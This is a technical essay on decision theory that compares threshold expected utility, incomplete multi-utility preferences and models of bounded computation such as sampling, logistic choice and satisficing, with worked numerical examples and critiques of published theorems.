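Ordinary expected utility predicts the agent's choices better when the options are further apart. If the options' expected utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10, an agent with a threshold of 1 is indifferent between the two options in 19 per cent of randomly drawn pairs, and an agent with a threshold of 0.1 is indifferent in about 2 per cent. But people and machines rarely face randomly drawn options. Often someone has already removed the bad ones, and if the expected utilities of the rest all lie within the threshold k of one another, the agent has no strict preferences among them for the utility function to predict.

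## Theorems on incomplete preferences: small differences and conflicting standards

An agent may lack a strict preference because it misses small differences or because its standards conflict. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, describe a patient who must choose between 20 more years of life at 70 per cent quality and 15 more years at 90 per cent but may have no clear preference.

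Either source of indifference could explain this. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second, so a patient who values treatments this way but cannot notice differences of up to one year would be indifferent. So would a patient who cares about both length and quality of life but has no settled rate for trading one against the other. Further choices can often distinguish the two patients.

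Economists usually model the second patient by dropping completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that this might be more realistic. Robert Aumann went further in 1962, calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because he doubted that even a perfectly rational person must satisfy it.

### Several utility functions at once

Aumann began the search for an expected-utility theorem without completeness, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a precise version in 2004. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, restate it. The theorem starts from weak preference and allows p ≽ q and q ≽ p to fail together. It assumes that ≽ is transitive, that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and that independence holds. It also assumes a strong form of continuity: if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its partner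 in another, the same is true of the two limits. When the set of outcomes is finite (or, more generally, compact), these conditions hold if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q under every function in the set.

With one function in the set, this is ordinary expected utility. With more than one, the agent leaves two options unranked whenever the functions rank them differently.

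For example, suppose an agent has two utility functions for money, the risk-neutral u(x) = x and the risk-seeking v(x) = x²/100. This slightly changes an example from Hara and colleagues to avoid a tie.

| Option | Expected u | Expected v |
|---|---|---|
| £60 for certain | 60 | 36 |
| £55 for certain | 55 | 30.25 |
| £100 on heads, nothing on tails | 50 | 50 |

Both functions rank £60 above £55, but u ranks both sure sums above the gamble and v ranks both below it. The agent therefore strictly prefers £60 to £55 but has no preference between either sum and the gamble, which is intransitive indifference.

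Like the person in the previous section who judges jobs on both pay and interest, this agent satisfies independence but not semitransitivity, so Fishburn's theorem doesn't apply to it. Independence holds because only the signs of the gaps matter to this agent, and mixing never changes the sign of a gap under either function. Semitransitivity fails because the agent strictly prefers £60 to £55 and £55 to £52 but cannot rank the gamble against any of the three.

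One can also describe this agent as complete but intransitive, using the first section's definition of ≽, under which p ≽ q if some function gives p at least as high a value as q. Hara and colleagues prove a theorem for preferences of this form too. The two descriptions differ only over ties. The function u gives the gamble the same value as a sure £50, while v gives it a higher value. The agent therefore strictly prefers the gamble under Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's rule, but not under the first section's rule, which requires every function to give the gamble a higher value.

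The same choice of description arises when an agent is unsure of the probabilities instead of the utilities. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares agents that hold several probability distributions at once. Requiring all the distributions to support a weak preference gives transitive but incomplete preferences, while requiring only one gives complete but intransitive ones. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* lists theories of bounded rationality among the uses of such models.

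### Thresholds that depend on direction

Koida put both sources of indifference into one model. In his motivating example, lottery q pays a sum x for certain, p pays x + 1 for certain, and r pays x − 50 or x + 100 with equal probability. Anyone who likes money prefers p to q, but a person might have no preference between r and either of the others. On average, r pays 24 more than p. If utility equals money, this person has a preference across a gap of 1 but none across a gap of 24, so no constant threshold fits.

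Koida therefore lets the threshold depend on the direction of the comparison, meaning which outcomes become more likely and which become less likely when one lottery replaces another. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from a bad outcome to a good one is a step in the same direction as moving 20 points between those outcomes, but half as long. The rule is

p ≻ q exactly when U(p) > U(q) + δ(p, q),

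where δ is the same for all steps in the same direction and may be infinite. The first six of Koida's seven axioms characterise this model; the seventh, indifference convexity, is what made the threshold constant. In his example, δ is zero when p gives at least as good a chance as q of reaching every sum of money and a better chance of reaching some. Otherwise it is infinite.

A single agent can have both finite and infinite thresholds. Suppose someone ranks one lottery over jobs above another only if its expected scores for pay and for interest are both higher by more than 1. If the differences are 0.6 and 0.6, this person has no preference, but doubling both would create one, so the threshold in that direction is finite. If the differences are 5 and −0.5, no multiple of them would create a preference, so the threshold in that direction is infinite.

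Koida's Theorem 6 shows that if full independence replaces the weaker version in his list, every threshold is either zero or infinite. With a finite threshold above zero, the agent would miss a short step in some direction but notice a longer one in the same direction, and independence requires the agent to treat the two alike. So under full independence, all intransitive indifference comes from conflicting standards.

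Theorems 3 and 4 concern the trace. According to Theorem 3, the trace ranks p at least as high as q exactly when p does at least as well under every utility function that gets the direction of all the agent's strict preferences right. Theorem 4 adds that indifference due to a finite threshold turns into a strict ranking in the trace, while indifference due to an infinite threshold remains as incomparability. (Koida sets aside boundary cases, such as the tie between the gamble and £50.)

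The trace does not rank the earlier gamble against a sure £60, because their comparisons with third options conflict in the same way as the two utility functions. A sure £65 beats £60 but not the gamble, which suggests that £60 is the weaker option. But a coin toss for £102 beats the gamble but not £60, which suggests that the gamble is weaker.

Theorem 3 is not exactly right for an agent with a positive threshold. With the previous section's outcomes, worth 10, 4 and 0, and a constant threshold of 1, the trace ranks the middle outcome for certain above a 38 per cent chance of the best one, which is worth 3.8. This is because the agent strictly prefers a lottery worth 4.9 to the gamble but not to the sure outcome. Yet, as the previous section explained, a middle utility of 3.5 also fits the direction of every strict preference, and it reverses this ranking. The utility functions therefore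 disagree about a pair that the trace ranks. Koida's proof omits the condition that a strictly preferred lottery must be far enough away as well as in a favourable direction. The discrepancy shrinks as the threshold gets smaller relative to the range of outcomes.

### The small-improvement test

Koida remarks that failures to discriminate between options disappear as the options get further apart, while a conflict of tastes persists however far apart they are. This suggests a test that improves one of two unranked options slightly, then by more, and checks whether a strict preference appears.

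*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a technical post on a proposal for AI agents that accept shutdown, infers a "preferential gap" whenever an option improves without changing which options are permissible to choose. But a threshold agent can behave this way too, so one such improvement is not enough to establish a gap.

Suppose an agent values lotteries at their expected payout and does not notice differences of up to £10. It is indifferent between £45 and a coin toss for £100, which it values at £50, and it remains indifferent if the sure sum rises to £46. The agent strictly prefers £56 to £45, but it is still indifferent between £56 and the gamble because their values differ by less than £10. If the sure sum rises again to £67, the agent notices the improvement and now strictly prefers the sure sum to the gamble.

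For any agent with a constant threshold, two successive improvements are enough if the agent notices each in a direct comparison. This follows from semitransitivity, so an observer can use the test without knowing the agent's utilities or threshold.

The agent with two utility functions starts with no preference between £55 and the gamble. It strictly prefers £56 to £55, £57 to £56, and so on up to £70, yet it still doesn't rank any of these sums against the gamble. Both functions favour the sure sum only when it reaches £71. The agent therefore still has no preference after fifteen noticeable improvements, whereas a threshold agent would have needed at most two to form one. The person from the first section who ranks jobs only when one is better on both pay and interest is a more extreme case, because no rise in pay will make that person prefer a dull job to a more interesting one.

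The number of noticeable steps is more informative than the size of the final improvement. Karni and Vierø measure the incompleteness of tastes by the width of the range of sure sums that the agent cannot rank against a lottery. This range runs from £40 to £60 for the threshold agent and from £50 to about £70.71 for the agent with two utility functions, so the widths are almost equal. The agents differ in how they compare sums inside the range, where only the threshold agent misses a difference of £1.

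If two noticeable improvements fail to settle a comparison, a constant threshold cannot explain why. Conflicting standards are a likely explanation, but not the only one. The person in Fishburn's example, who could tell $367 from $366 but could not rank either against a gamble, may have had only a vague idea of what the gamble was worth.

A variation on the test enlarges the existing difference without changing its direction. If two lotteries over jobs share an 80 per cent chance of the same job, removing that shared part and comparing only the remaining 20 per cent multiplies every difference by five. For the person who requires a lead of more than 1 on both pay and interest, differences of 3 and 0.5 become 15 and 2.5, so the person now strictly prefers one lottery. Differences of 3 and −0.5 become 15 and −2.5, so the pair stays unranked.

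The difference between two lotteries can be enlarged in the same direction only until they share no possible outcomes, because probabilities can't exceed 1. If the person's threshold were 3 instead of 1, the difference of 2.5 in interest would still be too small, and an observer could not tell this indifference from a conflict. Koida's construction treats the threshold as infinite in such a case. A finding of incomparability therefore depends on which outcomes are available, and adding better or worse ones may show that the agent only had a large threshold. Fishburn's gamble and a sure sum also share no outcomes, so enlarging the difference cannot settle his example.

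### A cost of incompleteness under risk

Multi-utility agents keep independence, but Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that they may have to give up an equally plausible principle, Negative Dominance. This principle requires that an agent strictly prefer one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

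Lederman's example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no preference about exchanging one for the other. In the trade (4, −2), the consumer gains four apples and loses two oranges. The consumer can't rank (4, −2) or (−2, 4) against keeping what they have, (0, 0). A lottery with an even chance of each trade has an average result of (1, 1), which the consumer would strictly prefer to (0, 0). Valuing the lottery by its average therefore makes it better than (0, 0). But the consumer will end up with one of the two trades, and prefers neither to (0, 0).

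One might blame the averaging, since it discards the fact that each gain comes with a loss. Lederman's main result removes that escape. It assumes only that the consumer values gambles in a single fruit at their average, and then uses independence:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
2. By independence, a coin toss between these two gambles is also as good as (0, 0). It gives equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
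3. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4), makes the lottery strictly better than (0, 0).
4. The outcomes (4, 0) and (4, −4) now differ only in oranges, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).
5. By independence again, an even chance of (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is strictly better than (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

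The conflict can arise even when some exchanges are ranked. Suppose the consumer approves of a trade only if it is a gain at two exchange rates, one valuing an apple at two oranges and the other at half an orange. Neither (4, −3) nor (−3, 4) is a gain at both rates, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), is. A multi-utility agent that values lotteries by their averages faces this problem whenever its exchange rates differ. As written, Lederman's five-step argument works only if one rate is more than four times the other, though he claims that it extends to any two rates.

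A threshold agent always satisfies Negative Dominance, because if one lottery is worth more than another by over k, then the best outcome of the first exceeds the worst outcome of the second by over k. So an agent that misses small differences violates independence but satisfies Negative Dominance, while an agent with conflicting standards cannot satisfy both if it also values simple gambles at their average.

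Defenders of multi-utility models can reject Negative Dominance, which their models already violate in these examples. They can also drop the assumption about gambles in a single fruit. Lederman shows that a multi-utility agent satisfies Negative Dominance if its set contains every utility function that never falls as the amount of either fruit increases, though such an agent leaves a great many lotteries unranked.

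Lederman's own proposal weakens independence. The agent must value a lottery at its average only if it can rank all the lottery's possible outcomes against one another. He proves that this rule is consistent with Negative Dominance and with stochastic dominance, which requires the agent to prefer a lottery that gives better chances of better outcomes. But he found no simple formula for such preferences, and the violations of independence are strange. In the version he proves consistent, a coin toss between two gambles that are each exactly as good as getting nothing need not itself be exactly as good as getting nothing.

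Another reply is to reject incompleteness. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) combines a weak form of Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of incompleteness in moral and prudential value. This conclusion is about what is better, so it does not show that actual agents have complete preferences.

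The intuition behind Negative Dominance can also be disputed. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two unranked prizes goes in the left box and which in the right, and someone then adds £1 to the left box. However the coin landed, the chooser has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the chooser must still prefer the left box, which offers the same chances at the two prizes, each with £1 added. They reject an argument from the "primacy of final outcomes", and Lederman's appeal to what the consumer will take home is similar. But one can accept their conclusion and keep Negative Dominance, because the chooser does prefer each prize with £1 added to the same prize without it.

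### What independence leaves by itself

Hara and colleagues also consider preferences without completeness, transitivity or continuity. They show that any preference that satisfies independence and ranks each lottery at least as good as itself still has a form of expected-utility representation, which they call coalitional. The agent has a collection of groups of utility functions, and p ≽ q exactly when every group contains at least one function that gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. Restoring the dropped axioms restricts the groups.

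| Axioms added to independence | What the groups can look like |
|---|---|
| None | Any collection |
| Completeness | Every two groups have a function in common |
| Completeness, continuity, no cycles of strict preference | All the groups have a function in common |
| Completeness, continuity, transitive strict preference | There is only one group |
| Transitivity, continuity | Each group contains only one function |
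| Completeness, transitivity, continuity | There is one group with one function |

The weakest conditions allow even cycles of strict preference. Suppose there are three utility functions and the groups are the three possible pairs of them. Then p ≽ q exactly when at least two of the three functions rank p at least as high as q, which is majority rule. If the functions rank three outcomes, from best to worst, in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are complete and satisfy independence, but they depart much further from transitivity than the intransitive indifference in the coffee example.

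Intransitive indifference belongs in the table's fourth row, where strict preference is still transitive, so it cannot explain preference reversal. In experiments on preference reversal, people choose one lottery over another but set a lower minimum selling price for the one they chose. If p ≻ q and strict preference is transitive, an agent that strictly prefers a sum of money to p also strictly prefers it to q, so its minimum price for p cannot be lower than its minimum price for q. Hara and colleagues construct an agent that shows the reversal without strict cycles, but its strict preference is not transitive.

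When there are no strict cycles, the function common to all the groups is useful for making choices. If the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility under that function, it never strictly prefers another option on the menu. A strict preference would require every function in some group to favour the other option, and the common function belongs to every group. The function may still predict the agent's choices poorly, since the agent could just as consistently choose something else.

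## Models of limited computation: where thresholds come from and when they pay

The theorems take the threshold k as given. How a real agent computes its preferences determines whether it has a threshold and whether it would do better without one. Limited computation can lead to intransitive indifference, but it can also leave indifference transitive or produce cycles of strict preference.

### Rounding, tolerance and memory

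Suppose an agent rounds the value of each option down to a whole number. It misses the gap of 0.8 between 1.9 and 1.1 but notices the gap of 0.2 between 1.1 and 0.9. Like the rounding agent in the earlier sections, it has transitive indifference but violates independence.

Any agent that scores each option separately and then compares the scores exactly has transitive indifference, however crude the scores are. Intransitive indifference requires a limit in the comparison, as when an agent keeps exact values but ignores small differences between them. Precision therefore does not determine whether an agent's indifference is transitive. Indifference is transitive for a program that stores values in eight bits and compares them exactly, but not for a far more precise program that ignores differences below a millionth.

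Using a tolerance with several criteria can do more damage by making preferences cyclic. Suppose an agent compares jobs on pay, and considers interest only if the pay scores differ by 1 or less. Job A scores 1.2 for pay and 0 for interest, B scores 0.6 and 1, and C scores 0 and 2. The agent prefers B to A and C to B because they are more interesting, but it prefers A to C because their pay scores differ by more than 1. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this rule, the lexicographic semiorder, in 1969, and *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2023) generalises it into a full model of boundedly rational choice. The rule is still used to generate test data. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making in complex discrete choice tasks* (2026) simulates choosers who ignore differences of up to 0.2 and pick at random if no attribute differs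 by more.

Adding up the criteria does not avoid the problem if the agent first ignores small differences on each one. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) reports the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's result that a tolerance on one scale produces only intransitive indifference, while tolerances on two scales can produce A ≻ B ~ C ≻ A.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein applied a similar idea to lotteries that offer a single prize. If two lotteries have similar probabilities but clearly different prizes, the agent chooses by the prize. It might prefer a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000, but prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000. The first pair is the second pair with every probability divided by four, so an agent that satisfies independence could not have both preferences. An agent with a constant threshold on expected utility could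 not have both either, because dividing the probabilities can turn its preference into indifference but cannot reverse it.

Limited memory has a different effect. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) describes an agent that learns by trial and error but remembers only the payoff from its latest choice. The agent adds that payoff to a fixed initial leaning towards the option, and is more likely to choose an option next if its total is higher. If x counts as preferred to y when the agent chooses x more than half the time in the long run, these strict preferences can be intransitive, and they violate independence. Both failures are due to the short memory. As the memory gets longer, the agent's behaviour approaches a standard model of noisy choice that has neither.

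### A threshold from sampling

One source of tolerance is noise. Suppose an agent cannot read off an option's value and has to estimate it by averaging noisy samples, as a chess program might by playing out many simulated games from a position. If the samples have a standard deviation of 10 and the agent takes 200 for each option, the standard error of the estimated difference between two options is

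10 × √(2/200) = 1.

An estimated difference of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Suppose the agent forms a strict preference only if the estimates differ by more than 2. When two options are equally good, it will form a mistaken preference about 5 per cent of the time. When one option is better, the agent's chance of noticing depends on how much better it is.

| True gap | Chance of noticing it |
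|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |

The agent therefore does not reliably detect gaps below about 2, and detection is nearly certain only when the gap reaches about 4. With a standard deviation of σ and n samples per option, this rule gives a threshold of 2σ√(2/n), so halving the threshold takes four times as many samples. Here, reducing it from 2 to 1 takes 800 samples per option, and reducing it from 2 to 0.2 takes 20,000.

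Noise alone does not produce a semiorder. If the agent stores one estimate for each option and compares the estimates exactly, it has an ordinary ranking with some mistakes. If it stores the estimates and ignores differences of up to 2, it has an exact semiorder based on slightly wrong utilities. If it draws new samples for every pair and always prefers the higher estimate, it can have strict cycles, which occur one time in four when three options are equally good.

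A constant threshold also requires the noise to be equal for all options. Consider an agent that values money at face value and estimates a gamble by simulating it. A coin toss for $1,000 or nothing has a standard deviation of $500, so the average of 200 simulated tosses has a standard error of about $35. The agent cannot reliably rank the gamble against any sure sum between about $430 and $570. But sure sums require no simulation, so it strictly prefers $501 to $500 and $500 to $499. These preferences violate semitransitivity, as in Fishburn's example of the gamble and the three sure sums. Sampling is a natural explanation for thresholds, but in this case it does not lead to threshold expected utility.

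Even an agent that calculates without noise may need a tolerance. In *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, the blogger DRMacIver imagines lotteries whose probabilities depend on computer programs. Each probability's digits are all 0 until a certain program halts, and 1 after that. To compare two such lotteries exactly, an agent would have to determine whether the programs ever halt, which no general procedure can do. An agent with a tolerance can stop once it has calculated enough decimal places to know either which probability is larger or that the two are nearly equal.

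The same argument rules out a sharp threshold, because determining exactly whether a gap exceeds k is as hard as determining whether it exceeds zero. For lotteries like these, a program can guarantee at most a strict preference when the gap is above one size and no strict preference when it is below a smaller size. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) studies a generalisation of semiorders with this form, in which one threshold is the smallest difference that a person sometimes perceives and the other is the smallest that the person perceives reliably.

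### When ignoring a difference pays

Once an agent has taken its samples and must choose, a threshold only makes it less likely to choose the better option. If the true gap between two options is 1 and the estimated gap has a standard error of 1, an agent that takes the option with the higher estimate gets the better one 84 per cent of the time. An agent that tosses a coin whenever the estimates differ by 2 or less gets the better one only 58 per cent of the time. A threshold can help only by sparing the agent something else, such as taking further samples or swapping one option for another.

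A threshold can save many samples because small gaps take many samples to detect. For the standard error to be half the true gap, the agent in this example needs 8 samples per option if the gap is 10, 200 if it is 2, and 20,000 if it is 0.2. As the gap shrinks, the loss from choosing the worse option shrinks too, but the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. DRMacIver calls this Fredkin's paradox: the hardest choices are between very similar options. He advises not caring and letting such choices be more or less random.

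Suppose the difference in utility between two options is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The average difference is 1, and a coin toss picks the worse option half the time, so it loses 0.5 on average. Finding out which option is better is therefore worth at most 0.5. If a procedure always finds the better option but running it lowers utility by 0.6, the agent does better on average by tossing a coin.

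With 200 samples per option, an agent that takes the option with the higher estimate loses only about 0.115 on average. With 800 per option, it would lose about 0.031. The 1,200 additional samples across the two options therefore reduce the average loss by 0.084, so they are worth taking only if the loss from drawing each one is less than 0.00007.

The best number of samples minimizes the combined loss from mistakes and sampling. In this example, the average loss from mistakes is roughly 25/n if n is not too small, and sampling adds a loss of 2cn, where c is the loss per sample. The total is lowest when n = √(12.5/c), which is about 350 per option when c is 0.0001. Halving the threshold takes four times as many samples, which is optimal only if c falls by a factor of 16. Faster machines should therefore have smaller thresholds, but in this model the thresholds shrink slowly.

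All these figures are for a single choice. An agent that repeats the same choice many times can use the same samples each time, so a smaller threshold is worthwhile.

### Semiorders as cuts of choice probabilities

Luce proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination, the semiorder in 1956 and a model of noisy choice in 1959. In the second, the agent may choose any available option, with probability proportional to that option's positive value v. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, points out that the semiorder does not specify what the agent does when it cannot tell two options apart, while the 1959 model gives even a terrible option some chance of being chosen over a wonderful one.

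If u is the logarithm of v, then the 1959 model makes the chance of choosing x over y depend only on the difference in u:

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−[u(x) − u(y)])).

Suppose an agent chooses by the logistic rule, and we count a preference as strict only if the agent chooses the favoured option more than 75 per cent of the time. The odds must then exceed 3 to 1, so the difference in utility must exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. With utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the agent chooses the better of two neighbouring options 69 per cent of the time and the best over the worst 83 per cent of the time. By this standard, it is indifferent between neighbours but strictly prefers the best to the worst.

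| Choices needed for a strict preference | Threshold k | Preferences among 0, 0.8 and 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 0 | All three in strict order |
| More than 60% | 0.41 | All three in strict order |
| More than 75% | 1.10 | Only 1.6 ≻ 0 |
| More than 85% | 1.73 | No strict preferences |

Every cut above 50 per cent gives a semiorder, so one noisy agent has a family of them. Roberts (1969), in *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*, studied when the semiorders in such a family are compatible, and found that almost all the conditions he considered were equivalent. The observer chooses the cut, so one should check whether the pattern appears at more than one cut before claiming that a noisy agent's indifference is intransitive.

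Applying a cutoff to the choice probabilities also reproduces the failure of independence. Take lotteries worth 3 and 1.5, as in the earlier example of mixing. The agent chooses the better one 82 per cent of the time. When both are mixed half and half with a third lottery, the gap in value falls to 0.75 and the agent chooses the better mixture 68 per cent of the time. The strict preference therefore disappears under a 75 per cent cutoff, although independence still holds under a 50 per cent cutoff.

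*Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness* (Ryan 2017) gives the conditions under which choice probabilities depend in this way on differences in expected utility, correcting an earlier theorem by Pavlo Blavatskyy. One condition replaces independence. If two lotteries are each mixed with a third in the same proportion, the probability of choosing the first mixture over the second must not depend on the third lottery. Mixing may lower the probability from 82 to 68 per cent, for example, as long as it does so for every third lottery. Under another condition, strong stochastic transitivity, an agent that chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

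Ryan's framework also separates two kinds of threshold. Under the logistic rule, any difference in utility moves the choice probability away from 50 per cent, so the agent has a threshold only relative to a chosen cut-off. A difference of 0.1, for example, moves the probability to 52.5 per cent, which an observer could distinguish from a coin toss after about 1,600 repetitions. But the probability might instead stay at exactly 50 per cent until the difference exceeds some minimum, which is then the agent's own threshold. Repeating a direct choice would never reveal a smaller difference, so an observer would have to compare both options with a third, as the trace does.

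Horan combines Luce's two theories. The agent first eliminates every option that is clearly worse than another on the menu, then chooses among the rest with probability proportional to their values, v. Suppose A, B and C have values of 4, 2 and 1, and one option is clearly worse than another if its value is less than a third of the other's. The agent always chooses A over C, but chooses A over B and B over C only two thirds of the time. Given all three, it eliminates C and chooses A two thirds of the time, whereas Luce's 1959 model would give C a one-in-seven chance.

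This reveals the semiorder without an arbitrary cutoff, because x is strictly preferred to y exactly when the agent never chooses y over x. One can also measure how much better A is than C, even though the agent always chooses A over C, by comparing both with B. A is twice as likely to be chosen as B, and B is twice as likely as C, so A's value is four times C's. This works only if a chain of options, each imperfectly distinguished from the next, connects A to C, as in the row of coffee cups.

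*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) has a similar model with a different first stage. One utility function sorts the options into levels, and the agent always chooses from the highest level available. A second function determines the choice probabilities within that level. Being on the same level is transitive, so this model is a noisy version of an agent that rounds, while the other model is a noisy version of one that compares with a tolerance.

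The economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention offers an economic justification for the logistic rule as well. In this theory, the agent decides how much to learn about its options and incurs a utility penalty for the information it acquires. The usual measure of information is the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two options look equally promising beforehand and the penalty is λ per unit of information, the best policy follows the logistic rule with every utility difference divided by λ. At the 75 per cent cut, the threshold is therefore λ ln 3, so halving the penalty halves the threshold. In the sampling model, halving the threshold required reducing the penalty to a sixteenth. How quickly thresholds should shrink as the penalty for computation falls thus depends heavily on which model of that penalty is right.

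### Satisficing

The best-known alternative to maximisation is satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed it because he saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the calculations standard theory requires. In his example, a house seller regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller accepts the first satisfactory one.

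A satisficer can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

Suzuki calls threshold utility maximisation a typical example of satisficing, but the two differ. The satisficing seller treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike and ranks both above $14,000. A fixed standard divides prices into only two classes, so the seller's indifference is transitive. The seller is like the agent that rounds, with a single boundary between the rounded values.

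Satisficing can coincide with maximising expected utility. A seller who maximises the chance of getting a satisfactory price also maximises expected utility if satisfactory prices have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. Simon's own rule is stricter because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. Under that rule, a 99 per cent chance of a satisfactory price is no better than no chance, which violates independence.

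Intransitive indifference can appear if the standard changes. Simon suggests that people raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. Suppose the seller's standard is sometimes $15,000 and sometimes $20,000. The seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 only when the standard is high, and $16,000 to $14,000 only when it is low, but always prefers $25,000 to $14,000. The seller's indifference is transitive at any one moment, but an observer who counts only the preferences that appear every time would record indifference between neighbouring prices and a strict preference for the highest over the lowest.

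### Equilibrium among agents with thresholds

Threshold expected utility is closely related to epsilon-equilibrium in game theory, in which each player's strategy earns within some small amount, ε, of the best response's payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, no player strictly prefers to change strategy while the others keep theirs. If the players have a threshold of k, this means only that nobody could gain more than k by changing. *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation* therefore offers a foundation for epsilon-equilibrium. Dalkıran traces the concept to Roy Radner's 1980 work and presents it as an example of Simon's bounded rationality.

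Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* shows how much a small ε can change. Several firms compete for a known number of periods and could all profit by restricting output. If they optimise exactly, each will cheat in the last period, when nobody can retaliate. That removes the reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the first. But suppose a firm would gain 5 by cheating in the last of 100 periods, an average of 0.05 per period. If firms care about average profit and ignore differences of up to 0.1, none strictly prefers to cheat.

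Radner found that when the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given length of time. When there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to the competitive one. In the first case, firms profit from ignoring small gains even if this saves no computation, because their rivals do the same and customers pay higher prices.

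### Does counting the costs restore expected utility?

An agent that tosses a coin to save a cost of 0.6 behaves sensibly, even though it will often pick the worse option. To capture this, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a program as bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine achieves higher expected utility in its environment. Resource-rational analysis, developed by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, applies a similar standard to human thinking. By this standard, an agent is rational if no other way of choosing available to it would do better on average after subtracting the costs of computation.

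One could object that if the coin-tossing program is rational because it has the highest expected utility after accounting for the time spent calculating, then it maximises expected utility after all. On this view, its preferences looked intransitive only because the description of the outcomes left out that time. Getting A after an hour of calculation is a different outcome from getting A immediately.

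The objection confuses a designer's ranking of programs with a program's ranking of options. The designer can rank programs by expected utility, less a penalty for computation, and that ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the best program may ignore utility differences of up to 1. If options A, B and C have utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, that program is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C. Its indifference is intransitive, and it also violates independence for lotteries over these options. The designer's utility function therefore need not represent the preferences shown by the program's choices.

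Including the disutility of computation in the outcomes does not remove the intransitivity either. The program has already done the comparison by the time it picks A or B, so this disutility is the same for both. Subtracting it from each leaves A better than B by 0.6. The disutility explains only why the program stopped before it found that gap.

One could instead treat "B when the alternative was A" and "B when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. No outcome would then appear in two comparisons, so transitivity would have nothing to apply to. Any pattern of choices between pairs, including strict cycles, would pass the test, and we would learn nothing about the agent from a pass. Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, makes a related complaint about methods for assigning utilities. These methods always produce numbers, but if no utility function fits the original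 preferences, the numbers cannot fit them either. He recommends looking for a different representation, such as one with a threshold.

The objection is correct about whether to deliberate, which is a different choice from the one between A and B. An agent facing that choice can take A, take B, or give up 0.6 in utility to find out which is better. In the example where a coin toss loses 0.5, an agent that declines to deliberate is maximising expected utility. One should count the utility lost to deliberation when predicting how long an agent will deliberate or which program a careful designer would install. Counting it is much less useful for predicting which of two similar options the installed program will pick.

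The objection also assumes that the agent's threshold is the best one for its circumstances, but many agents ignore differences that would be easy to detect and worth detecting. Simon conceded that if an agent could measure all its payoffs and the resources it uses in searching on one scale, one could calculate how persistent it should be. His central argument was that agents generally do not know what resources a search will take.

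### Deciding how long to deliberate

An agent that weighs the effort of thinking must also decide how much effort to spend on the weighing. That decision also takes effort, and so on. If the agent had to make every one of these decisions before acting, it would never act.

In Simon's example of a house seller, using an acceptance price is easy because the seller only checks whether today's offer exceeds it. Setting the price optimally is harder because it must equal the expected proceeds from refusing today's offer and setting the best price on every later day.

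Suppose the seller has three days left and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000. On the last day the seller accepts any offer, and the average offer is £50,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse anything below £50,000. That policy yields £62,500 on average, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything below £62,500.

The calculation is short, but it requires knowing the distribution of offers on every future day. Simon's more realistic seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities. The regress ends because the seller has not tried to optimise this rule.

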